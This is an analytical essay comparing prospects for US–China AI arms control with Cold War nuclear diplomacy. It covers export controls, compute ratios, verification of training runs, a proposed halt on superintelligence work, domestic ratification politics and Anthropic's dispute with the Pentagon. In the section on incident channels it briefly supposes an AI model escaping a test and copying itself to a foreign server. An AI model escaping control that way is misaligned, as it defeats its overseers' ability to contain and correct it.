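The law firm Morrison Foerster explains the rule's terms in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Since 19 November 2026, suppliers anywhere have needed a licence to provide advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to supply "significant" compute to companies from China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

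Compute counts as significant above 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, so the rule also covers much smaller operations. Linked data centres count as one, so a Chinese company can't avoid the limit by renting a few hundred chips in each of several connected buildings.

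The rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Washington sees a high risk that the chips will be sent on to China. American companies are exempt if they file monthly reports (Stan 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Several middle powers thus depend more on Washington's permission than before.

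The rule had some effect within weeks. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) cites reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and that banks paused loans for related projects. It also notes that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

American policy had moved in the opposite direction in January 2026, when BIS began to consider exports to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case. CFR, arguing against looser controls, estimated that three million H200s would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 has about the same raw processing power as an H100, so three million would also exceed all the compute China had at the end of 2025. But the effect of one large sale would fade, because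 new global capacity was doubling every nine months by October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

Rhodium modelled how many times more compute the United States would have than Chinese firms under two policies. In one, Chinese firms rent chips through American cloud companies. In the other, Washington stops smuggling and unlicensed rental, and withdraws the H200 licences.

| American policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
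|---|---|---|---|
| Regulated rental | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict controls | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

The projected American lead in 2030 is the same under regulated rental with slow Chinese growth as under strict controls with fast Chinese growth. Washington can therefore change the balance a great deal over the next year or two, but after that the result depends increasingly on Chinese factories. Rhodium thinks the most likely policy is a muddled compromise between regulated rental and strict controls.

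China's main recent measure is a proposal, made on 16 October 2026, to control exports of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. According to the state-run Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), 14 would be banned from export and 26 restricted. The bans would cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, AI agents that serve defence or vital infrastructure, and some chip designs. According to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*, Beijing called the revision routine and said it was not aimed at any particular country.

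The proposals would do little to change China's share of compute. They could make it harder to install some Chinese models on foreign servers, but AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) notes that foreigners could still use models running in China online. The two governments did not negotiate their measures with each other, so the measures are not arms control, even though they affect who has the technology.

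### Models that anyone can download

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, which suggests China's lag was then near the short end of its usual range of four to 14 months.

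Nuclear weapons had no real equivalent to published model weights. A state could steal a warhead design, but it still needed uranium or plutonium and the factories to build the weapon. Someone who downloads a model has the finished product, though running many copies takes a lot of chips. If Washington and Beijing agreed to keep a dangerous capability to themselves but let companies continue publishing weights, the rest of the world would, at the recent pace, have it about four months later.

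A joint ban by the United States and China on publishing the most capable models' weights might still stop most such releases, because nearly all the companies that can train models close to the frontier are in those two countries. The ban could not recall models already released, and smaller developers keep finding cheaper methods. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model with nearly 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4, achieved comparable results on several tests.

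Current export controls do not stop AI technology from spreading. A US rule in November removed an unenforced export-control category for certain model weights, and China's draft controls exempt technology that open-source releases have already made public, according to AsiaOne.

### Closer to 1960 or to 1970?

In 1960 the Soviet Union had roughly 1,600 nuclear warheads and the United States more than 18,000. The table compares the nuclear balance in 1960 and 1970 with AI in 2025 and 2026.

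| Measure | AI now | Nuclear arms, 1960 | Nuclear arms, 1970 | Closer to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second power's stock as a share of the leader's | 14% of compute | About 9% of warheads | 44% of warheads | 1960 |
| Share held by all other countries | 18% | Under 1% | About 1% | Neither |
| Second power's technology | About seven months behind | Ahead in some areas; first ICBM flight in 1957 | About four years behind in MIRVs | 1970, with a shorter lag |
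| Second power's output as a share of the leader's | 60% of notable models | – | – | No direct equivalent |

The financial gap between the United States and China is unlike the US–Soviet gap in either year. In 1970 the Soviet military budget was more than four-fifths of the American one, while Chinese AI companies earn about a tenth as much as two of their American rivals. If notable models are the right measure, however, China is already closer to the United States than the Soviet Union was in warheads during the SALT talks.

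The trends also differ. The Soviet stockpile had reached 20 percent of the American one by 1965 and kept catching up, so both governments could see parity approaching. China's position in compute was getting worse in the first half of 2026. In Rhodium's most favourable case for China, Chinese compute reaches a third of the American level by 2030, about where the Soviet Union stood in warheads between 1965 and 1970. In the least favourable case, it falls to 6 percent, further behind than the Soviet Union was in 1960.

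## What does the Cold War record predict for a US–China agreement on AI?

The Cold War supports at least five predictions about an agreement between the United States and China to limit AI. Three come from what the United States and the Soviet Union did, and two from theories about when states cooperate.

| Prediction | Source | Can events test it yet? |
|---|---|---|
| Two governments will settle more between themselves than in a larger group | Waltz's theory and the count of pairs | Partly |
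| The country that is ahead will protect its lead, and the country behind will refuse a freeze | The failure to ban MIRVs in 1970 and the rejected freeze of 1964 | Only for the country ahead |
| Emergency channels and incident rules will come before ceilings | The 1963 hotline and the 1971 accident agreement, both earlier than SALT I | Yes, but the test is easy to pass |
| Ceilings will cover only what each side can count | SALT I's limits on launchers | No, because there is no ceiling |
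| Each government will strongly fear that the other will gain more | Snidal's and Waltz's work on relative gains | No, without a third power to compare |

Having only two parties makes bargaining easier, which helps agreement, but it also makes each side more afraid of the other's gains, which hinders it. A supporter of the two-party claim could therefore explain any success or failure. Both effects can hold if they apply to different kinds of agreement. In that case, we should expect Washington and Beijing to agree fairly quickly on how to warn each other of accidents, but to get stuck on anything that changes who is ahead. An early agreement to limit compute would be evidence against this prediction.

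A leading country may offer to freeze totals that favour it, while a weaker one may welcome rules that mainly slow the leader. In 1964 the United States, which was ahead, proposed a freeze on strategic weapons, and the Soviet Union refused. Six years later the United States would not give up MIRVs, the technology in which it was furthest ahead.

### The talks from 2024 to 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and issued no joint statement. That November, in Lima, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government had to give up much, since neither had announced any plan to let a computer launch its missiles. The leaders also did not define control, so an officer with two minutes to approve a computer's recommendation would still technically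 be in control. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar pledge together in 2022, so a promise of this kind does not require that there be only two parties.

US and Chinese teams discussed AI again in September 2026, during trade consultations shortly before Xi's state visit, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). President Donald Trump sounded reluctant. Business Standard's *Trump to discuss AI with Xi* (2026) quotes his social media post of 24 September, in which he said he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is". In the same post, he said this was China's position too, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Yet Xi urged safeguards that day, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Trump's description of China's position and the report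 of Xi's remarks could both be accurate if Xi wanted general principles but no binding limits on Chinese developers.

After the visit, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and a separate channel for AI-related incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) and the White House described the arrangements in nearly the same terms. The two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), which relied on a Chinese statement that gave few details.

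Neither government has said what would count as an incident. The United States had proposed alerts for incidents serious enough to threaten national security (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). In mid-November, EconoTimes found no public statement about who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert (*U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

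The 1971 US–Soviet accidents agreement required each side to notify the other of specific events, such as a warning system detecting an unidentified object. AI has no trigger as obvious as that. If an American company's model escaped from a test and copied itself to a server in Shanghai, one official might see a computer crime and another a danger to both countries. Reporting the escape would also reveal to Beijing some of what the model can do.

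Some people on the Chinese side want firmer rules. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, published a list of possible topics for the November talks, which Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* reprinted. The two countries would first agree on how to grade risks and which model behaviours count as a serious loss of control. They would then decide which incidents to report, how quickly to report them, what information to share, and how to respond if a government fails to report. The list is a commentator's summary of conversations with people close to the talks, so it may not be China's negotiating position.

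Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that both thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day he said he opposed strong regulation of the technology and would not allow it, which is compatible with agreeing to guardrails only if they are very modest.

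The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a more definite result. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he told CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He also said that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions". These promises differ, because a ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles would break the first but probably not the second.

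An oral summary by one side is weaker evidence than a joint text, but Bessent's version is plausible. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reported that Xi, speaking in Shenzhen, called for AI to remain under human control. If Bessent is right, the two governments have extended their 2024 principle of human control from nuclear weapons to major military operations in general, but they still have not limited any weapon, chip or model.

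### Did the dialogue meet in November?

There appears to be no public report that the November round took place or that either government cancelled it. On 10 November Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the two countries had talked at a technical level but had nothing to announce. He called the matter "still a work in progress", according to Prokerala's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026).

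Bessent was more optimistic that day. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the Shenzhen meeting to advance the dialogue and the two countries to share how they test advanced models before release. On 24 November, five days after the summit, a caption in Gilad Abiri's Caixin article still described the next round as due that month.

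Officials may have met without announcing it, or they may count the leaders' conversation as the next round. If the meeting has been delayed, the delay is still short. The invasion of Czechoslovakia delayed SALT by more than a year, and the talks still led to a treaty. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Warnings before ceilings

So far, events have followed the Cold War order. The two governments have agreed on an incident channel and on military crisis communications, but have not agreed to any ceilings. This only weakly supports the prediction, since almost any theory would predict that distrustful rivals start with agreements that require them to give up little.

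Emergency channels don't reliably lead to limits on weapons. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline nine years before SALT I. India and Pakistan have had a military hotline since 1971 and agreed in 2005 to notify each other of ballistic missile tests, but they have never limited the size of their nuclear arsenals. India also worries about China, so this is not a pure two-party case, but it still shows that two rivals can exchange warnings for decades without agreeing to such limits.

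A communication channel between the US and China is useful only if both sides answer it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two countries' defence ministers, and China declined. A warning about a runaway AI model could be worthless after a few hours, so staffing the channel well may matter more than announcing it.

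### Would the leader accept a limit?

The Trump administration's statements and actions fit the prediction that the country ahead will protect its lead. According to The Straits Times, Trump was reluctant in September to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In November Bessent said that American laboratories had to stay ahead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. The administration also tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen summit.

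But Trump might reject limits even without a lead to protect, because his administration objects to international regulation in general. It has asked the G20 not to govern AI, and Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Biden is a rough comparison, because he also had a lead to protect but was friendlier to regulation. His administration required American developers to report their largest training runs but never proposed a ceiling to China. This gives the prediction some support beyond Trump's own opinions.

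The other half of the prediction is untested because the United States has not offered China a freeze. China has about 14 percent as much compute as the United States, so a freeze would fix a ratio of about seven to one. That is worse for China than the four-to-one ratio in ICBMs that the Soviet Union refused in 1964. Other kinds of limit would affect the two countries very differently. In the table, the United States starts with 100 units of compute and China with 14.

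| Limit | Effect on the United States | Effect on China |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze on total compute | Keeps 100 units | Stays at 14 |
| Equal ceiling of 50 units | Gives up half its compute | Can grow to more than three times its present size |
| No training run may use more than 5 units at once | Can train 20 such models side by side | Can train two |

A cap on the size of a training run is probably the easiest limit to defend in both Washington and Beijing. Chinese developers could train models as large as the American ones, while American companies could still train more of them and serve more customers. But the cap is much harder to check from outside than a limit on the number of data centres, because a government would have to know what the other side's chips were computing as well as how many there were.

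Bessent also said that China was probably "many years behind" in making its own chips. If American officials believe this, they have little reason to trade away their advantage now. They would have more reason if they looked at the best AI models, where China's lag has averaged only seven months.

### Two governments or many?

The two governments disagree about whether to negotiate AI rules only between themselves. Washington prefers to deal with Beijing directly. China's foreign ministry said on 28 September that it was ready to continue talks with Washington, but that the United Nations should have a central role in governing AI, according to Xinhua. The Yuyuan Tantian article likewise proposed a wider framework in which more countries would have a voice.

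The dialogue, the incident channel and the reported understanding on military decisions all came from two-party talks, which modestly supports the idea that two countries can agree more easily than many. This evidence would be stronger if the United States had tried equally hard in larger forums. But it opposes AI rules at the G20 on principle, so a lack of results there would be little evidence that larger groups find it harder to agree.

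It is equally hard to tell how much bipolarity contributes to each side's fear of the other's gains. American officials often talk about staying ahead of China, but they might talk the same way if India or the European Union also had frontier models. The evidence is better for the narrower claim that rivals agree when the balance of power is not at stake. Bessent said the promise to keep humans involved had "nothing to do with competition", and that rivalry over AI would not affect it. He could hardly have said the same about a limit on chips, which would directly affect that rivalry.

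### What could each side check?

SALT I limited missile launchers partly because satellites could count them. A silo takes a long time to build, stays in place and has only one use. Data centres share some of these features. An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, so 50,000 of them can draw 35 megawatts. Cooling and other equipment can roughly double that, to about as much power as 50,000 American homes use. A satellite can photograph the building, its cooling units and its electrical substation.

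A photograph of a data center can't show what the chips inside are doing. The same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions, much as the same missile could carry one warhead or several. Individual chips are harder to track than data centers, because a smuggler can carry some in a suitcase. Models are the hardest to monitor, because their weights are files that anyone with access can copy, and a better training method may exist only in a researcher's notes.

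| | What a satellite sees | What stays hidden | What closer inspection could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile silo | The silo itself | The number of warheads on the missile | A warhead count, as New START allowed |
| Data centre | The building, its cooling and its power supply | What the chips are computing | Records and spot checks |
| AI chip | Nothing | Who has it and where | Counts at the factory and serial numbers |
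| Model weights and training methods | Nothing | Nearly everything | Interviews and tips from insiders |

Yonadav Shavit, an American computer scientist, proposed a way in 2023 to check how declared chips have been used. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was training, and the developer would keep a record of how it trained the model. Inspectors would then take a random sample of chips and rerun parts of the training to see whether the snapshots matched the record.

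The sample does not need to be large. If 1 percent of the declared chips had taken part in a forbidden training run, each random check would have a 99 percent chance of missing the violation, but 300 checks would have only about a 5 percent chance (0.99^300) of all missing it. Inspectors would therefore catch it about 95 percent of the time, whether the country had 100,000 declared chips or ten million.

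Undeclared chips are a much bigger problem. Epoch AI's low and high estimates of the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 differ by the equivalent of about 1.3 million H100s, enough for 26 training clusters of 50,000 chips each. Epoch made those estimates without inspectors or Chinese cooperation, so a treaty could narrow the range considerably. A few factories also make nearly all the world's leading chips, and inspectors could count them there, an advantage that SALT's negotiators did not have. China would have to let inspectors into its own factories too.

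The prediction that governments limit only what they can count has one exception. In April 1972, a month before SALT I, the United States, the Soviet Union and many other countries signed a convention banning biological weapons. The United States gave up little by signing, because it had already renounced these weapons in 1969. The convention had no inspections, and laboratories are easy to hide. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its programme to employ tens of thousands of people. Governments can therefore agree to ban things nobody can count, but they may not comply. A US–China promise to keep humans in military decisions has the same problem, because neither government can look inside the other's command systems to check it.

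### A proposal to halt the most dangerous work

The most detailed plan for an agreement goes much further than the two governments have. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop work towards AI far more capable than humans. They argue that nobody yet knows how to build such AI safely and that it could cause human extinction. Under the plan, people could keep using today's models.

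The plan would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (FLOP) and require monitoring of runs from 10²² FLOP upwards. The upper limit is about a twentieth of what outside researchers think OpenAI used to train GPT-4, released in 2023. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Governments would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify.

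The time needed for a training run explains the threshold of 16 chips, which looks extremely strict. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best, and perhaps 40 percent of that in real training. One chip would therefore need about 29,000 days to reach the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Sixteen chips would need about five years, and 1,000 chips would need about a month. The table also shows how long a cheater would need for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the limit.

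| Hidden H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 500 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years |
| 50,000 | 14 hours | 58 days |

On these figures, inspectors could safely miss a few hundred chips but not tens of thousands. That margin would shrink as training methods improved. If researchers halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, they would need only one thirty-second as much after five years. A thousand hidden chips could then match the present 10²⁶ run in about three months instead of eight years. The plan therefore restricts research as well as chips. Governments would find the research restrictions hardest to enforce, because inspectors would have to follow what thousands of scientists write and discuss rather than count machines.

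A halt would be easier to agree on in one respect than a freeze on total compute, because both countries would have the same limit on training. But the United States would give up much of the advantage it gets from having more chips. The Cold War record suggests that a leading country will refuse to do this unless it believes that winning the race is itself dangerous. Scher and colleagues believe it is, and much of the disagreement about their plan is about whether they are right. In the nuclear case, both governments knew that they would lose an all-out war. American and Chinese leaders have not shown that they think the same of a race to superintelligence, and Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their plan does not yet exist.

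Fear of cheating would also be greater than under SALT. The United States could tolerate some doubt about Soviet compliance because its submarines could have retaliated even if the Soviets cheated. If one country's secret AI model could quickly design its own successors, a rival government that waited to investigate might fall too far behind to recover. Opponents of a halt can reasonably argue that this makes even a small chance of cheating unacceptable. Supporters can answer that the same danger exists without an agreement, when both countries are racing openly and neither has inspectors in the other's data centres.

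Inspections could endanger the inspected country, because anyone who examines a data centre closely enough to prove compliance may also learn how to sabotage it or copy what it contains. This is Coe and Vaynman's point about monitoring, applied to AI. A halt would reduce part of this risk by leaving fewer new methods to steal, but inspections could still reveal the locations of data centres that also serve the armed forces.

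Limiting missiles also saved money, because missiles earned nothing for the country that owned them. New AI models bring in large revenues, and a government that stopped their development would have to explain the loss to investors, customers and its own military. Keeping existing models in use would reduce this loss but not eliminate it.

The United States and the Soviet Union used the Non-Proliferation Treaty to restrain other countries before limiting their own missiles. Washington and Beijing could also start with a less demanding agreement, to keep models that help people make biological weapons away from everyone else, since neither would fall behind the other. That would be awkward for China, which has told other countries they deserve a larger voice in governing AI and whose companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models.

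## Do private AI developers turn two parties into many?

When Washington and Moscow limited their missiles, each government owned the missiles it was limiting. Boeing built Minuteman missiles for the US Air Force and Lockheed built submarine missiles for the Navy, but neither company could keep the missiles or decide where to aim them. Soviet missile designers worked for the state. By contrast, private companies own most of the models an AI agreement would limit, along with the data and much of the expertise behind them.

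These companies also depend much less on government money. Segal puts US government spending on nondefence AI research at about $3.3 billion in fiscal year 2025, about 3 percent of what private investors put into American AI in 2024. Segal adds that the leading companies understand their models better than regulators do. A government that wants to negotiate a ceiling may therefore have to ask the companies it plans to restrict where to set it.

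Private AI developers would add difficulty mostly inside each country, between the government and its own companies. Companies don't sign treaties, so OpenAI would not need to strike a bargain with Alibaba. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Ferguson (2026) describes two simultaneous races, one between the superpowers and one among about five American companies. If every company did count as a party, the prospects would be discouraging, because five American companies, five Chinese ones and two governments would make 12 parties and 66 pairs.

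### Bargaining at two tables

The political scientist Putnam (1988) described diplomacy as a game that leaders play at two tables. They negotiate with foreign governments at one and with domestic legislators, officials and interest groups at the other, who can reject an agreement made abroad.

Putnam used "ratification" for any process a country needs to approve an agreement or carry it out, whether or not anyone votes. If a government promises the International Monetary Fund to cut spending and the labour unions refuse to cooperate, ratification has failed. In 1930 Japan's military had a special role in ratifying the London naval treaty. By Putnam's definition, a developer that would have to cancel a training run is one of the ratifiers of an AI treaty.

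A country's win-set is the set of agreements that would get enough support at home. Two governments can agree only if their win-sets overlap, so a small win-set makes failure more likely. A small win-set can also help a negotiator, who can truthfully say that nothing more generous would pass. For example, American officials told Panama during the canal negotiations that at least 67 senators had to accept the treaty.

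Putnam also distinguished voluntary defection, in which a government cheats because it expects to gain, from involuntary defection, in which it can't deliver what it promised. Outsiders may struggle to tell the two apart, and a government that cheats on purpose can pretend it had no choice. If an American developer broke an AI ceiling, Washington could plausibly say it had not known. Beijing would find this harder to claim, because most foreigners assume that the Communist Party controls Chinese companies.

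Putnam thought talks like SALT were fairly simple in domestic politics. Nobody at home complains that a treaty cuts the other side's weapons too much, so people disagree mainly about how hard to bargain. A limit on AI would divide the companies more sharply, since a cap on the largest training runs would hurt the leading developer and help those just behind it.

### Did weapons laboratories have a similar say?

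The American nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore, had considerable influence over test bans. In 1957 Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence of Livermore told President Eisenhower that more tests could lead to bombs with almost no fallout, which made him doubt for a while whether he wanted a ban. Teller testified against the Limited Test Ban Treaty in 1963. The Senate approved the treaty 80 to 19, but President Kennedy had first promised a vigorous programme of underground tests and continued support for the laboratories.

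In 1978 the directors of both weapons laboratories warned President Carter that they could not vouch for old warheads without testing, and his support for a complete test ban weakened. President Clinton later won the laboratories' cautious backing for a ban by funding a large programme to maintain warheads without test explosions, but the Senate rejected the test ban treaty in 1999.

The laboratories were influential because few politicians could judge for themselves whether an untested warhead would work. AI developers have a similar advantage over officials today.

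Cases in which a missile contractor changed the terms of SALT are harder to find. The contractors' clearest influence was indirect. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and the Joint Chiefs of Staff tied their support for SALT I to new weapons, including the Trident submarine and the B-1 bomber, which meant more work for contractors. *The Ratification Premium*, an article on the domestic politics of arms control, argues more generally that leaders can get around domestic constraints by making deals with other elites. On the Soviet side, the missile factories had pushed for the SS-20.

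But no laboratory or contractor could go on testing or deploying a weapon after its government had told it to stop, whereas an AI developer with its own data centres could keep training a model, at least until someone noticed.

### What the main developers could do

The developers differ in what they could offer a US–China agreement and in how they could damage it. The table gives possibilities, not predictions.

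| Developer | How it could help | How it could do harm |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (US) | Report incidents quickly and slow its own work | Speed up while a rival pauses |
| Anthropic (US) | Delay training and admit outside evaluators | Lobby for a longer American lead, which Beijing would resent |
| Google (US) | Open the records of the AI chips it designs for itself | Rely on those chips if a limit covered only Nvidia's |
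| Meta (US) | Keep its most capable models closed | Publish the weights of a model that both governments wanted to contain |
| xAI (US) | Declare new data centres early | Build them faster than inspectors can register them |
| Alibaba (China) | Share records from its cloud business | Publish weights, or rent compute to developers who evade the limits |
| DeepSeek (China) | Tell regulators about cheaper training methods | Publish such methods, so that a cap on compute restrains less |
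| Moonshot AI and Zhipu (China) | Delay the release of weights | Release them before a ban takes effect |
| ByteDance (China) | Declare the compute it uses abroad | Move training to data centres outside China |

### One developer against two governments

Suppose Washington and Beijing negotiate a cap on the computation used to train any one model. Washington would accept a cap of 60 units or more, because a lower one would cost American companies too much. Beijing would accept 120 or less, because its developers could not afford larger runs. The win-sets overlap between 60 and 120, and the governments settle on 100.

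One American developer has planned a run of 200 units and persuades 34 senators to vote against any cap below 150. Washington's win-set now starts at 150 and Beijing's still ends at 120, so no agreement is possible. If the developer had held out only for 90, it would have helped American negotiators, who could have told Beijing that the Senate would reject any cap below 90.

If the treaty caps each training run at 100 units of computation, the developer can still try to evade it by training a model with 100 units, declaring the run finished, and starting a second run of 100 from the same model. Each run stays within the cap, but the model has had 200 units of training. The negotiators could close this loophole by counting all the computation that went into a model, including any earlier model it was built from. They would then have to decide how to count a model trained on another model's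 answers.

The developer can also make the treaty's terms outdated without violating them. If its researchers find a method that needs half as much computation, a training run of 100 units produces what used to take 200. Beijing might conclude that the treaty had locked in an American advantage and demand a new cap of 50. A delay in ratification would also leave the terms outdated. A company whose training runs double in size every six months would go from 50 units to 200 during a year of Senate hearings, and would then ask the government to let it keep a model trained with twice the permitted computation.

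### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows how far one developer can resist its own government. This account relies mainly on the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked the company to permit "all lawful uses" of its AI model, Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. It said that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in mass surveillance.

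On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had other suppliers who "would never hold any veto power" over it. He gave the company three days to agree to provide Claude without restrictions. Otherwise, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it. The two threats were inconsistent, since the first treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second as essential to it. Anthropic refused. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and the Pentagon labeled it a supply-chain risk.

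Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two different laws to designate it a supply chain risk. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority held that the president and the secretary must decide how to balance the risks.

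The courts also disagreed about how much control Anthropic has over Claude. The California court found that Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical way to enforce its two limits, which existed only in the contract. The majority in Washington stressed that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The California court had considered one such incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial version.

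At the hearing in May, a judge who later joined the majority called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The government had conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other models. If unpredictability is enough to justify exclusion, the Pentagon could exclude almost any AI developer that displeased it.

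Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes the Pentagon's case for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but argues that the military can't base its plans on a vital supplier that reserves control over lawful uses. In Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic replies that the Washington ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

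Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because since 2018 it has reversed several rulings that favoured the executive.

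Whatever the courts decide, Anthropic could veto the use of its own product but not military policy, since the Pentagon could buy from another company. Arms control would give each company more power, because a ceiling on AI works only if every capable developer obeys it, whereas the Pentagon needs only one willing supplier. If ten companies each had a 95 percent chance of complying, and their decisions were independent, the chance that all ten would comply would be about 60 percent.

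### Pauses and pledges

Companies can also restrain themselves before any government asks. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no incident prompted the delay. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to help develop more capable ones.

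Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Six weeks would use up half of a company's three-month lead over its nearest American rival, but only about a fifth of a seven-month lead over China. The domestic race is therefore more pressing for a developer deciding whether to pause alone, which supports Ferguson's picture of two races.

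In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) welcomes Amodei's essay but argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead is far shorter than that, so Lifland thinks an agreement with China is probably necessary. Amodei considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He wants American law to require outside testing and limit how fast AI can improve itself.

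In September Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, urged the UN Security Council to agree on shared rules. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also discusses OpenAI's interest in pacing. Companies that want rules could enlarge the American win-set, because a treaty would also hold back their rivals. But Roytburg notes that a few rich companies could most easily afford extensive testing and verification, so smaller developers have reason to be suspicious.

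Ferguson wants a binding agreement among all the companies to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public. American antitrust law might treat such an agreement as collusion unless the government approved it. Six countries and ten companies signed a looser pledge, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, on 9 November, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic signed, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and set no common limit on risk.

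The Paris Call shows that companies can join an international agreement that their own government stays out of, but not that they can replace the government, because nobody can enforce the pledge and two of the largest American developers are free to ignore it. Even governments have struggled to sustain informal restraint. The nuclear test moratorium that began in 1958 ended when the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961.

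### Can governments still command the companies?

Washington has strong powers that it has mostly chosen not to use. According to Ferguson, the federal centre that tests AI models has a budget of only $10 million, and an order that Trump signed in June 2026 merely asks companies to submit powerful models for review 30 days before release. The government could make such reviews compulsory. It can also restrict the chips that developers need to train larger models, and its chip rules of November 2026 affected shipments within weeks.

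The companies mainly influence whether Washington uses these powers. Leading the Future, a political group backed by OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, raised more than $125 million in about a year to oppose strict AI rules. Missile contractors lobbied too, but they were asking the government to buy their products, and a government that had signed a treaty could stop buying. AI developers could still sell to other customers if the government stopped buying from them.

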